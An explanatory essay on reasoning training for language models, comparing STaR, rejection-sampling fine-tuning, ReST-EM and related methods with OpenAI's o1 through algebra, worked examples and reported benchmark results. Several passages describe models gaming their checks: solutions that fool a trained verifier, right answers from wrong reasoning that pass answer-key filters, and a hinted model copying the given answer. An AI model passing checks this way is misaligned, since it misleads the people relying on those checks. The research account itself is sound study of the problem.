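# From STaR and Expert Iteration to o1: Was Reasoning Training a Scale-up of Known Methods?

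## What is being compared, and what would count as a break

Reasoning training means training a language model on solutions it wrote itself, in domains where something outside the model can check the result. It suits mathematics and programming best, because solutions can be checked against an answer key or a set of tests. Researchers built several versions between 2017 and 2024, including expert iteration (2017) and STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022). In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Many people called o1 a new paradigm. Whether it was one, or a scaled-up version of published methods, depends on what those methods did and on what "new" means.

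### Base models and chains of thought

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it only on this task, using a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token at each position more probable, by minimising the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). The result is called a base model.

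A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3, a model of the same size with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

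Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it can use the same objective as pre-training. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on worked solutions to school math problems with GPT-3's original next-token objective. The training of o1 also began from a pre-trained model; OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) lists public data, data from partnerships and in-house data as its pre-training data.

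A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Older papers call it a rationale. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, use the example of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The fraction reduces to (x + 1)/x, so the whole expression equals 1 whatever x is. In their tests, GPT-4o and Claude, two strong models of the time, never gave the right value when they answered directly. When told to work step by step, such models factor, cancel and arrive at 1. Each written token becomes input for the next prediction, so a longer chain lets the model spend more computation on one answer.

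Writing out steps can raise or lower a model's accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give final answers with no working, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. In the same year, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported the opposite on harder problems, where models scored lower when they wrote out a solution first than when they answered at once. Steps may help when most of them are right and mislead the model when they are not. If so, training should aim to improve the quality of the model's own working.

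### Sampling and checking

A program writes a solution by drawing one token at a time from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so two candidate tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% become roughly 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Higher temperatures give more varied samples, but also more bad ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that one code-writing model did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 with a hundred.

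In reinforcement learning, the model in this role is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. Samples are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model and off-policy if they come from an older version or another model.

A verifier is whatever scores a sampled solution, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code on inputs with known outputs), a proof checker or a second trained model. A score from any of the first three, with no human judgement involved, is a verifiable reward. Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs it on a few inputs and returns 1 if every output is right.

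Trained verifiers are less dependable than answer keys. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by their final answers, and trained a second model to predict the label. Some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning and were still labelled correct. When the verifier picked the best of many candidates, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then declined. They attributed the decline to solutions that fool the verifier, which a wider search is more likely to find. An answer key also accepts flawed reasoning that leads to the right answer, but it rarely accepts a wrong answer.

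Repeated sampling also needs its own measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of independent attempts, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10% and ten attempts, pass@k is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In practice p must be estimated, and putting the estimate into this formula gives values that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew a larger number of samples (n = 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct one.

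Pass@k has to be calculated separately for each problem. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 10%. Real models fall between this case and one where every problem is equally likely to be solved. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model Codex solved in a single sample with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In a hundred attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first two at least once, but would have only about a 39% chance of solving the third.

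Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the correct sample. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the test problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the sample was chosen by the model's own average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when it was chosen by unit tests. Reasoning training can try to close the gap between 37.7% and 77.5%, which comes from problems that the model can solve but does not solve reliably.

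### The loop that the methods share

Nearly everything in the comparison is a version of one procedure:

1. Sample solutions to a set of problems from the current model.
2. Check each solution with a verifier.
3. Train the model so that solutions which passed become more probable.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

For the problem with a 10% success rate, ten samples contain one correct solution on average, though about a third of the time they contain none. Suppose training on the correct solutions raises the rate to 30%. The next ten samples contain three correct solutions on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. The model has improved its own training data, and people supplied only a problem with a checkable answer.

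The versions differ in whether they discard failed samples or train the model to make them less likely, in how many rounds they run, and in what they use to check the samples. The check can be quite loose. For example, Quiet-STaR (2024) scores reasoning by how much it helps the model predict the text that follows.

The loop works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because it learns from correct samples. It also gains little from problems it always solves. Lambert reports that many developers of later reasoning models therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A weak model may get nothing from a procedure that works well on a strong one, so any comparison between 2022 and 2024 is complicated by the difference in starting models.

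### The benchmarks

Five sets of problems recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their verifiers, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions in five levels of difficulty, with answers that a program can match exactly.
- CommonsenseQA, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, built, has 12,247 questions about everyday knowledge with five options each (where would one not want a fox? in a hen house), and people get 89% right.
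- miniF2F, from Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, has 488 mathematical statements in formal languages, from coursework to olympiad level, each of which needs a proof that a machine can check.
- AIME is a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students and a qualifier for the national olympiad; Hendrycks and colleagues place its problems at the top level of MATH.

A pass means different things on different benchmarks. Random guessing gets a fifth of CommonsenseQA questions right, so a correct answer there is weak evidence of sound reasoning. With a formal proof checker, a guessed answer fails unless it comes with a valid proof. Even so, Zheng and colleagues note that "find all" olympiad problems usually appear in miniF2F with the answer already supplied, which can make them much easier than the originals.

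### One dispute, four questions

o1 is a language model that writes a long internal chain of thought before it responds, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced it on 12 September 2024; the company has since marked it as deprecated. On the AIME of that year it averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning but never published the algorithm, and this is one reason why o1's status is in dispute. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, set out four procedures compatible with the announcement. In them a verifier filters whole solutions, scores partial ones, guides the sampling, or helps to combine several attempts into one. On the filtering account o1 would be a very large run of a method that was years old, though the post thinks that account too wasteful of computation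 to be likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. That is good evidence about R1 and indirect evidence about o1.

The other reason is that people who disagree about o1 are often talking about different things. Lambert describes o1 and R1 as mostly a "reallocation" of existing training stages. The Alignment Forum post places o1 firmly inside the existing way of building language models but also credits it with a new direction for scaling. Xiang and colleagues hold that o1 reasons in a way that earlier models did not. All three claims could be true, so "incremental or a break" works better as four separate questions.

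*Is the learning rule new?* The learning rule is the formula that turns checked samples into changes in the model's parameters. Filtered fine-tuning trains on the correct samples alone. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of samples that score above a baseline and lower the probability of those below it. The o1-style rule would count as a break only if the earlier methods do not contain it, even as a special case. The answer also depends on where one looks for precedents, because a rule can be new to language models but very old elsewhere. Lambert remarks, for example, that updating a model on whether its answer was correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning.

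*Is the source of the reward new?* It would be if o1-style training used a kind of feedback that its predecessors lacked, such as a trained judge good enough to reward reasoning on questions with no answer key. Training on a hundred times more problems with answer keys would not count, even if it greatly improved the results. Benchmarks were already using answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers to grade models by 2021, but grading a finished model is different from training it on the grade.

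*Is the reasoning different in kind?* Xiang and colleagues observe that textbooks print solutions but leave out the search that led to them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has a solution of a few sentences that very few contestants found. Most tried standard tools, such as convex hulls, and failed, while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry first. A model trained on printed solutions learns to go from the question to the steps to the answer. In their account, the real process also includes a series of unrecorded thoughts, some of them false starts, before the steps. They argue that o1 writes these thoughts out.

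Better evidence of a break than a longer chain of thought would be a model that drops an approach, tests a result or returns to an earlier step where previous models carried straight on. A chain ten times longer may only contain ten times as much of the same thing. The case is harder to judge if the base model already does these things in one sample out of a thousand. Training that makes them routine may change only how often they occur, and it is not obvious whether that is a difference in kind.

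*Are the results out of line with what more scale would have given?* Two forecasts from 2021 are a starting point. Cobbe and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that, with fine-tuning alone, a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters, more than 10^23 times the size of GPT-3, to reach 40% on MATH, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

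Almost any later success looks like a break when measured against those lines, so they are a poor baseline. GPT-4o had already reached 60% on MATH before o1 appeared, and nobody can build a model of 10^35 parameters. A fairer baseline would give the older methods the same base model as o1, as many samples per problem, and as much computation for further rounds of the loop. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning on each problem. This is evidence that the method scales, but it doesn't show how much the older methods would have improved with the same computation.

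## STaR: training on reasoning that reaches the right answer

STaR trains a model on its own rationales, using an answer key to choose which ones to keep. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed it for datasets that have thousands of questions and answers but no worked solutions. Having people write the missing rationales is expensive, and a program can generate them from templates only if someone already knows a general way to solve the problems. Few-shot prompting avoids both problems by placing a handful of worked examples before the question, so that the model continues in the same style. At the time, though, few-shot models usually did much worse than models fine-tuned on a large set of answers. STaR uses the few-shot prompt only to start a loop in which the model generates its own training set. Zelikman and colleagues took inspiration from expert iteration, an older reinforcement-learning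 method in which a model learns to imitate a slower, stronger expert.

### The algorithm

The inputs are a pre-trained model, a set of problems with answers, and a short prompt of examples with rationales (ten of them for CommonsenseQA). Each round goes as follows:

1. The current model reads the prompt and a problem, then writes one rationale and one answer. It does this once for every problem, at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).
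2. The model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
3. A program keeps every unhinted rationale that ended in the right answer.
4. Where the unhinted attempt failed, the program keeps the hinted rationale if that one ended in the right answer. It then deletes the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had found the rationale alone.
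5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept. The result writes the rationales for the next round.

STaR repeats this process until accuracy levels off. For CommonsenseQA, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option, and for addition it is the sum, placed before the working steps.

Zelikman and colleagues restarted fine-tuning from the original model in each round to avoid overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at new ones. Each round therefore affects the next only through the data it generates. The fifth model is still only one fine-tuning run away from the pre-trained model, but it learns from better rationales than the first did.

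### One round on three problems

Suppose that the training set contains three word problems:

- Rolls: a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 10. How many are left? (26)
- Tickets: four tickets cost $8 each, with a quarter off the total. What is the price? (24)
- Ages: Ana is twice as old as Ben, and in 6 years their ages will add up to 42. How old is Ana? (20)

| Problem | Without the hint | With the hint | Enters the training set |
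|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 10 = 26. Right | Not needed | The unhinted rationale |
| Tickets | 4 × 8 = 32, 32 − 4 = 28. Wrong | 4 × 8 = 32, a quarter of 32 is 8, 32 − 8 = 24. Right | The hinted rationale, without its hint |
| Ages | 42 ÷ 2 = 21. Wrong | 42 − 6 = 36, 36 ÷ 2 = 18. Wrong | Nothing |

The model fine-tuned on the two surviving rationales attempts all three problems again. If it now solves the tickets problem without a hint, its own rationale replaces the hinted one. The ages problem still has no rationale in the training set, and it will get one only if training on other problems happens to help the model solve it.

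### Filtering as a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning, and the algebra behind this is short. Take one problem x with correct answer y, and let the model produce a rationale r and an answer ŷ with probability p(r, ŷ | x). Give a reward of 1 if ŷ = y and 0 otherwise, and write this reward as 1(ŷ = y). The expected reward is the model's chance of answering correctly:

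J = Σ p(r, ŷ | x) · 1(ŷ = y), summed over all possible rationales and answers.

To increase J, training needs its gradient ∇J, the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. The reward does not depend on the parameters, so only p changes. The gradient of any probability p equals p · ∇log p, which gives

∇J = Σ p(r, ŷ | x) · 1(ŷ = y) · ∇log p(r, ŷ | x).

This is an average over the model's own samples, so a program can estimate it by drawing samples, computing the change that would make each one more probable, multiplying that change by the reward, and averaging the results. Wrong samples are multiplied by 0 and drop out, while each right one contributes ∇log p, the same as in ordinary next-token fine-tuning on that text. Discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the rest therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. The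 full objective sums J over all the problems in the dataset.

STaR matches a policy gradient exactly only for a single small step on random samples from the current model, and Zelikman and colleagues name two departures from this. STaR decodes greedily, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias the choice of rationales, and it takes many gradient steps on the same batch of samples. Greedy decoding has a noticeable effect on problems of medium difficulty. If a model solves a problem in 40% of random attempts, a policy gradient would on average learn from 40% of the samples, while STaR makes one attempt and either learns from it or doesn't. Restarting from the original model is a further departure, because from the second round onwards the samples come from a different model than the one being trained.

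Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, object to treating STaR as just an offline policy gradient and hold that the two have fundamentally different training dynamics. Their objection is mainly that existing convergence proofs for policy gradients show that the expected reward reaches an optimum, but not that the intermediate steps improve. That is a real gap in the proofs, but it does not change the algebra above. As a learning rule, then, STaR was already close to reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward in 2022, though it lacked a term that makes wrong samples less probable, as later methods such as GRPO have.

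Rationalization fits the algebra less well. The model samples the hinted rationales given both the question and the answer, and Zelikman and colleagues suggest viewing them as off-policy samples. A standard off-policy estimate would weight each rationale by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. STaR uses no such weights, so a rationale the model would almost never write without the hint counts as much as one it nearly wrote anyway. This lets the model learn from problems it can't solve by itself, but it also means training on text that may be quite unlike its own reasoning.

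### Results with GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with public weights and fine-tuning code. GPT-3 is about 30 times larger.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
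| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers | 73.0% | not reported |

The most useful comparison on CommonsenseQA is between STaR's 68.8% without rationalization and the 60.0% that the same model scored when fine-tuned to answer directly. Both used the same set of questions, but STaR trained on only 70% of them because it had no correct rationale for the rest. Rationalization raised that share to 87% and brought the small model within half a point of GPT-3.

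These gains depended on keeping the few-shot examples in the input during fine-tuning as well as during sampling. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out of fine-tuning, STaR without rationalization reached 60.9%, less than a percentage point above fine-tuning on answers alone, and STaR with rationalization reached 69.9%. They also reported each run's best result on the development set, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

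The GSM8K result more than triples the few-shot score but is still low. It took 36 rounds without rationalization, plus 10 more with it. Training started at 40 steps a round and grew by 20% each round until the researchers capped it at 7,912. By the end, the model had usable rationales for only 29% of the training problems, and rationalization had supplied just 0.5% of the dataset. Cobbe and colleagues' model of the same size had reached 20.6% after training on solutions written by people. The base models differed but scored about the same when fine-tuned on answers alone. This suggests that training on the model's own rationales was much less effective than training on human ones.

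The addition experiment shows that STaR can improve a model that starts out almost always wrong. Given examples with digit-by-digit working, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR with rationalization raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. A version fine-tuned to give sums without working reached 76.3%, but the comparison is loose because that version trained on 10,000 examples, while STaR drew 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 in every round.

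Without rationalization, the model learned addition in stages, generally doing badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once. In another run, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums around the twentieth round, and the model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen in training. Training also became less stable, for reasons they could not identify.

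Zelikman and colleagues then checked whether the rationales themselves had improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one. They also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, but the researchers did not take this as a sign of human-level explanation. The human-written rationales were poor, and one version of the set contained "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times.

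The rationales stayed short. On GSM8K the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution in 53% to 57% of cases, and otherwise it usually used fewer. Sometimes it found a real shortcut. One problem gave the numbers of cider, beer and mixed bottles in a van carrying 180 bottles, and asked how many the first house received if it got half of each kind. The human solution took seven steps, while the model halved 180. More often, when a solution was much shorter, the model had made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. STaR made ordinary worked solutions more reliable, but there is no sign in these experiments of the long searches that o1 writes out.

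### What the loop needs to start and to keep going

When Zelikman and colleagues tried STaR on GPT-2, a smaller and older model, the model could not begin improving, even on addition. They concluded that a model's few-shot accuracy must be above chance in the first round. Chang and colleagues worked out a version of this condition for a simplified STaR without rationalization.

In their smallest example, a problem has two steps, and each step has one right option and one wrong one. Two right steps lead to the right answer, but so do two wrong ones, because the errors cancel. If the model picks the right option 60% of the time at each step, both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%, so 52% of attempts reach the right answer and pass the filter. Among those, the first step is right in 36/52, or 69%, of cases. A model that learns this distribution exactly will pick the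 right option 69% of the time in the next round, then 84%, then 96%. The share of bad reasoning in the training set falls from 31% to 16% and then 4%.

If the model is at chance on one step but better than chance on the other, the loop still works. If it is at chance on both, it doesn't improve, because right and wrong reasoning are equally common among the attempts that pass. Chang and colleagues prove that with more steps, the loop works only if at most one step starts at chance. This may be why GPT-2 failed to improve, though nobody measured its accuracy step by step.

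The researchers tested the theory on small language models, including a GPT-2 whose weights they reset and retrained on noisy worked examples to set its starting accuracy at each step. On toy tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary, the share of wrong reasoning in the training data fell as predicted. When two steps started at chance accuracy, the steps that started above chance still improved, contrary to the theory, but overall accuracy did not approach its maximum. These results do not contradict the original failure with GPT-2, because they had already trained the models to the starting competence that the loop needs.

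A loop that starts well can also run out of problems to learn from, because a problem that the model always fails has a reward of 0 in every sample and adds nothing to the gradient. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) reports that on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied and difficult tasks, STaR never found a valid rationale for almost 10% of the training examples and did no better than a model tuned to answer directly. Each task had only about 150 training examples, against 9,741 for CommonsenseQA, and the paper suggests that the model had memorised its own rationales.

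Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing rationalization with more samples at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 and 0.7, which might solve problems that the greedy attempt missed. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with neither method. More random sampling produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition the working gradually became meaningless. It was also slow, since ten samples take about ten times as long as one. This finding may not carry over to stronger models, which reach fewer right answers through wrong reasoning. ReST-EM, a later method for larger models, relies on this kind of sampling.

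### Right answers from wrong reasoning

STaR assumes that a rationale which reaches the right answer is probably a good one. This is nearly always true for addition but a much less safe assumption on CommonsenseQA, where simple word-matching tricks raise the score from the 20% expected by chance to about 30%. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking, after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree", and the program kept this rationale because the answer was correct.

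Chang and colleagues assume that the model is never worse than chance at any step. If the model in the two-step example instead picks the right option only 40% of the time at both steps, two errors are more common than two correct steps among the attempts that pass. Each round of training then strengthens the errors, so accuracy climbs towards 100% while the reasoning becomes wrong every time. Errors seldom cancel so neatly in real problems, but true-or-false questions come close, because any faulty argument has about an even chance of reaching the right answer.

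Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues tested STaR on questions of that kind in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023). Each question listed rules, such as "every wumpus is feisty", and asked whether a statement followed from them. Two rounds of ordinary STaR gave the 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA no meaningful improvement. They then added a tool that limits the model's formal inferences to those a theorem prover has listed as valid. Training on every correct answer the model reached with the tool raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but some of those answers were still guesses made after a few valid steps. When they kept only answers that the formal steps proved, accuracy reached 86%. The loop was much the same throughout, so the stricter filter probably accounts for most of the difference between 80% and 86%.

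Even a sound rationale may not show how the model chose its answer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could pick an option at once and then write a justification for it. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, reports that accuracy-first training like STaR also often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

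### Doubts about rationalization

Giving the model the answer weakens the filter further, because the model can copy it. In the ages problem above, a hinted model might write "42 − 22 = 20" and pass. In one case from the actual experiments, GPT-J was asked where the courthouse in an American town is likely to be, with "center of town" marked as correct. It wrote that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, and concluded that the answer was the center of town. Zelikman and colleagues also found that the model learned that the hint was always right when they included hinted examples in training to keep it good at rationalization. In one rationale, the model argued for an airport and then gave the hinted answer, a train station.

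Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), who introduced ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data*, report that rationalization led to a "substantial increase in false positive solutions", meaning right answers with incorrect reasoning. They give no figures, and the remark comes from preliminary experiments, so it is weak evidence about the size of the problem. However, the hints would lead one to expect such an increase.

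Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, report a more detailed result from a different task, judging which of two responses is better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rationales written with the correct verdict given as a hint. On new examples from the same dataset, it matched their best STaR variant, which learned from failed rationales as well as successful ones. On a separate benchmark, it did worse than the model they had started from. They suspect that the hinted rationales were so unlike the model's own that it learned to imitate them on familiar material but did poorly elsewhere. Their experiment relied more on hints than the original STaR, which used them only where the model had failed.

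Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM. Instead, they drew many samples without hints for each problem, an approach Zelikman and colleagues had found harmful with GPT-J.

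## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and its repeated forms

STaR makes one greedy attempt at each problem, so a problem that the model solves one time in ten usually adds nothing to the training set unless a hint helps the model solve it. With 32 random samples, the model solves that problem at least once 97% of the time, and it solves even a problem with a 1% success rate more than a quarter of the time. Repeated sampling can also find several different solutions to one problem, which greedy decoding cannot.

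Random sampling had made GPT-J worse, but by 2023 researchers had stronger models. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* reports that Google's PaLM 2 also reached some right answers for wrong reasons but still improved on most tasks.

### One round with a hundred samples

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran a single round of sampling and filtering on GSM8K. They called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. (OpenAI's "reinforcement fine-tuning" has the same initials but is a different method.) The steps are:

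1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the human solutions to the 7,473 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each of those problems from the fine-tuned model, at temperature 0.7.
3. Discard every solution with a wrong final answer or a calculation that fails a check in Python.
4. Reduce each remaining solution to its list of equations, and keep one solution for each distinct list.
5. Add these solutions to the human ones, and fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the combined set.

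The earlier problem of four $8 tickets with a quarter off can be solved by computing 4 × 8 = 32, 32 × 0.25 = 8 and 32 − 8 = 24, or by computing 8 × 0.75 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. RFT keeps both solutions but drops a third that has the same equations as the first in different words. It treats 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different because seeing both can teach the model that the order doesn't matter. When Yuan and colleagues skipped step 4 and trained on every correct sample, training took much longer and accuracy was about the same.

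They tested RFT on LLaMA and LLaMA2, two families of open models from Meta:

| Model | Accuracy after human solutions only | Accuracy after RFT | Correct samples per problem | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
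| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained about five or six points each, and the 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing. It had the most correct samples, but most repeated the same few solutions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the training problems in step 1. At temperature 1.0 it produced 4.77 distinct solutions per problem, but sampling from a model this large took a lot of compute, and they did not search for the best temperature.

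They also pooled the samples of the four smaller models, which gave 12.84 distinct solutions per problem. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% after training on the pool. Some of that gain came from stronger models' solutions, so 41.7% is the better measure of what LLaMA-7B could reach by training on its own samples. The 33-billion-parameter model reached 57.9% after training on a pool that included its own samples, although those added few new solutions. Its failure to improve in the first experiment was therefore at least partly due to a lack of variety in its data. However, a 65-billion-parameter model did not improve even with the pool from the four smaller models.

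### ReST-EM and its target distribution

ReST-EM repeats the round. Singh and colleagues derived it from expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the relevant data is unobserved. Write p(y | x) for the model's probability of giving solution y to problem x, and r(x, y) for the reward of 1 or 0. The chance of success on one problem, called J in the algebra for STaR, is

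π(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible solutions.

The aim is to raise log π(x). The sum has too many terms to compute, so EM works with a lower bound on it. For any distribution q that gives probability only to correct solutions,

log π(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p),

where KL(q ‖ p) measures how far p is from q and equals 0 only when the two are identical. EM raises the bound in two alternating steps:

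- *E-step.* Hold the model fixed and choose the best q. The answer is q(y | x) = r(x, y) · p(y | x) / π(x), which is the current policy with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. To sample from q, a program only has to sample from the model and discard the failures.
- *M-step.* Hold q fixed and change the model to bring p as close to q as possible. This means maximising Σ q(y | x) · log p(y | x), which is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct samples.

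The target distribution is therefore proportional to the reward times the current policy. A policy gradient takes fresh samples after each small update, while EM samples once per round and then fits the model to those samples as well as it can. STaR ran many gradient steps on the same batch, which makes the method a looser approximation to a policy gradient but is a normal part of EM.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 6% to one correct solution to a problem, 4% to another, and 90% to all the wrong ones together. The target assigns the two correct solutions 60% and 40%. If training fitted this target perfectly, the model would solve the problem every time after one round. The filter would then discard nothing, so the next target would match the current policy and a second round would change nothing.

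The same is true of every training problem that the model can solve at all. If later rounds help, it is because the fit is imperfect. A finite sample misses some correct solutions, and some problems have none in the first batch. Training on the problems that do have solutions may help the model solve others, which then enter the training set in the next round. The EM argument also does not guarantee any improvement on test problems, where the score matters.

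Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests. At 32 samples, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gives about 29 correct solutions, while one that it solves 10% of the time gives about 3. Fine-tuning on all of them would give the easy problem nine times the weight of the hard one, although the model has much less left to learn from the easy one. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most 10 solutions per problem, which reduces the ratio to about three to one.

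The exact E-step would avoid this imbalance, because dividing by π(x) gives every problem the same total weight. Singh and colleagues' training objective omits that division, so each problem is weighted in proportion to its success rate. The cap is a simple way to undo part of this effect.

### What further rounds added

On MATH, PaLM 2-L, the largest model in the study, solved 41.0% of the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. When Singh and colleagues instead ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, it solved 40.3%. Repeating the loop seems to have helped a little more than sampling more at the start, but the difference is only 1.6 points, and some of it may be chance. In another experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which the researchers took as a sign of variation between runs. Repeating that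 experiment several times would have been too expensive.

On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round. In the second, accuracy fell on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems Chen and colleagues built to test Codex. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, because they had 2,342 training problems for APPS, compared with 7,500 for MATH.

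Larger models gained slightly more from ReST-EM than smaller ones, with gains of 6.34 points against 5.94 on MATH and 6.4 against 5.6 on APPS. With RFT, larger models had gained less. This may be because Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human solutions to the same problems before sampling, while Singh and colleagues began with a pre-trained model and a few worked examples. PaLM 2-L therefore had less opportunity to memorise a standard solution before its first round.

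Singh and colleagues also found that a model's own solutions were better training data than human ones. They took about 5,000 MATH problems for which they had at least one correct model sample, then fine-tuned one model on one human solution per problem and another on one model-written solution per problem. They suggest the model-written solutions worked better because they are closer to what the model would produce anyway. In STaR, which used GPT-J, self-written rationales had looked much less effective than human solutions, so the strength of the starting model may matter here too.

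After ReST-EM training, PaLM 2-L showed no major decline on BIG-Bench Hard, although narrow training can damage a model's other abilities. It also beat the pre-trained model on pass@k at every k tested, usually by the most at k = 1. The biggest gains came on problems that the pre-trained model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Singh and colleagues add that ReST-EM may not fully close the gap between a model's pass@1 and its pass@k for large k.

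### ReST, RAFT and TRICE

Three related methods from 2023 use the same loop with a different filter or training rule.

| Method | What scores the samples | What the model trains on | Where each round starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Answer key and arithmetic check | One solution per list of equations, plus human solutions | Pre-trained model, one round only |
| ReST-EM | Answer key or unit tests | Up to 10 correct solutions per problem | Pre-trained model |
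| ReST | Trained reward model | Samples above a rising threshold, plus human translations | Previous model |
| RAFT | Trained reward model | The best of K samples | Previous model |
| TRICE | Answer key | One stored correct rationale per problem, and wrong samples in reverse | Continuous updates |

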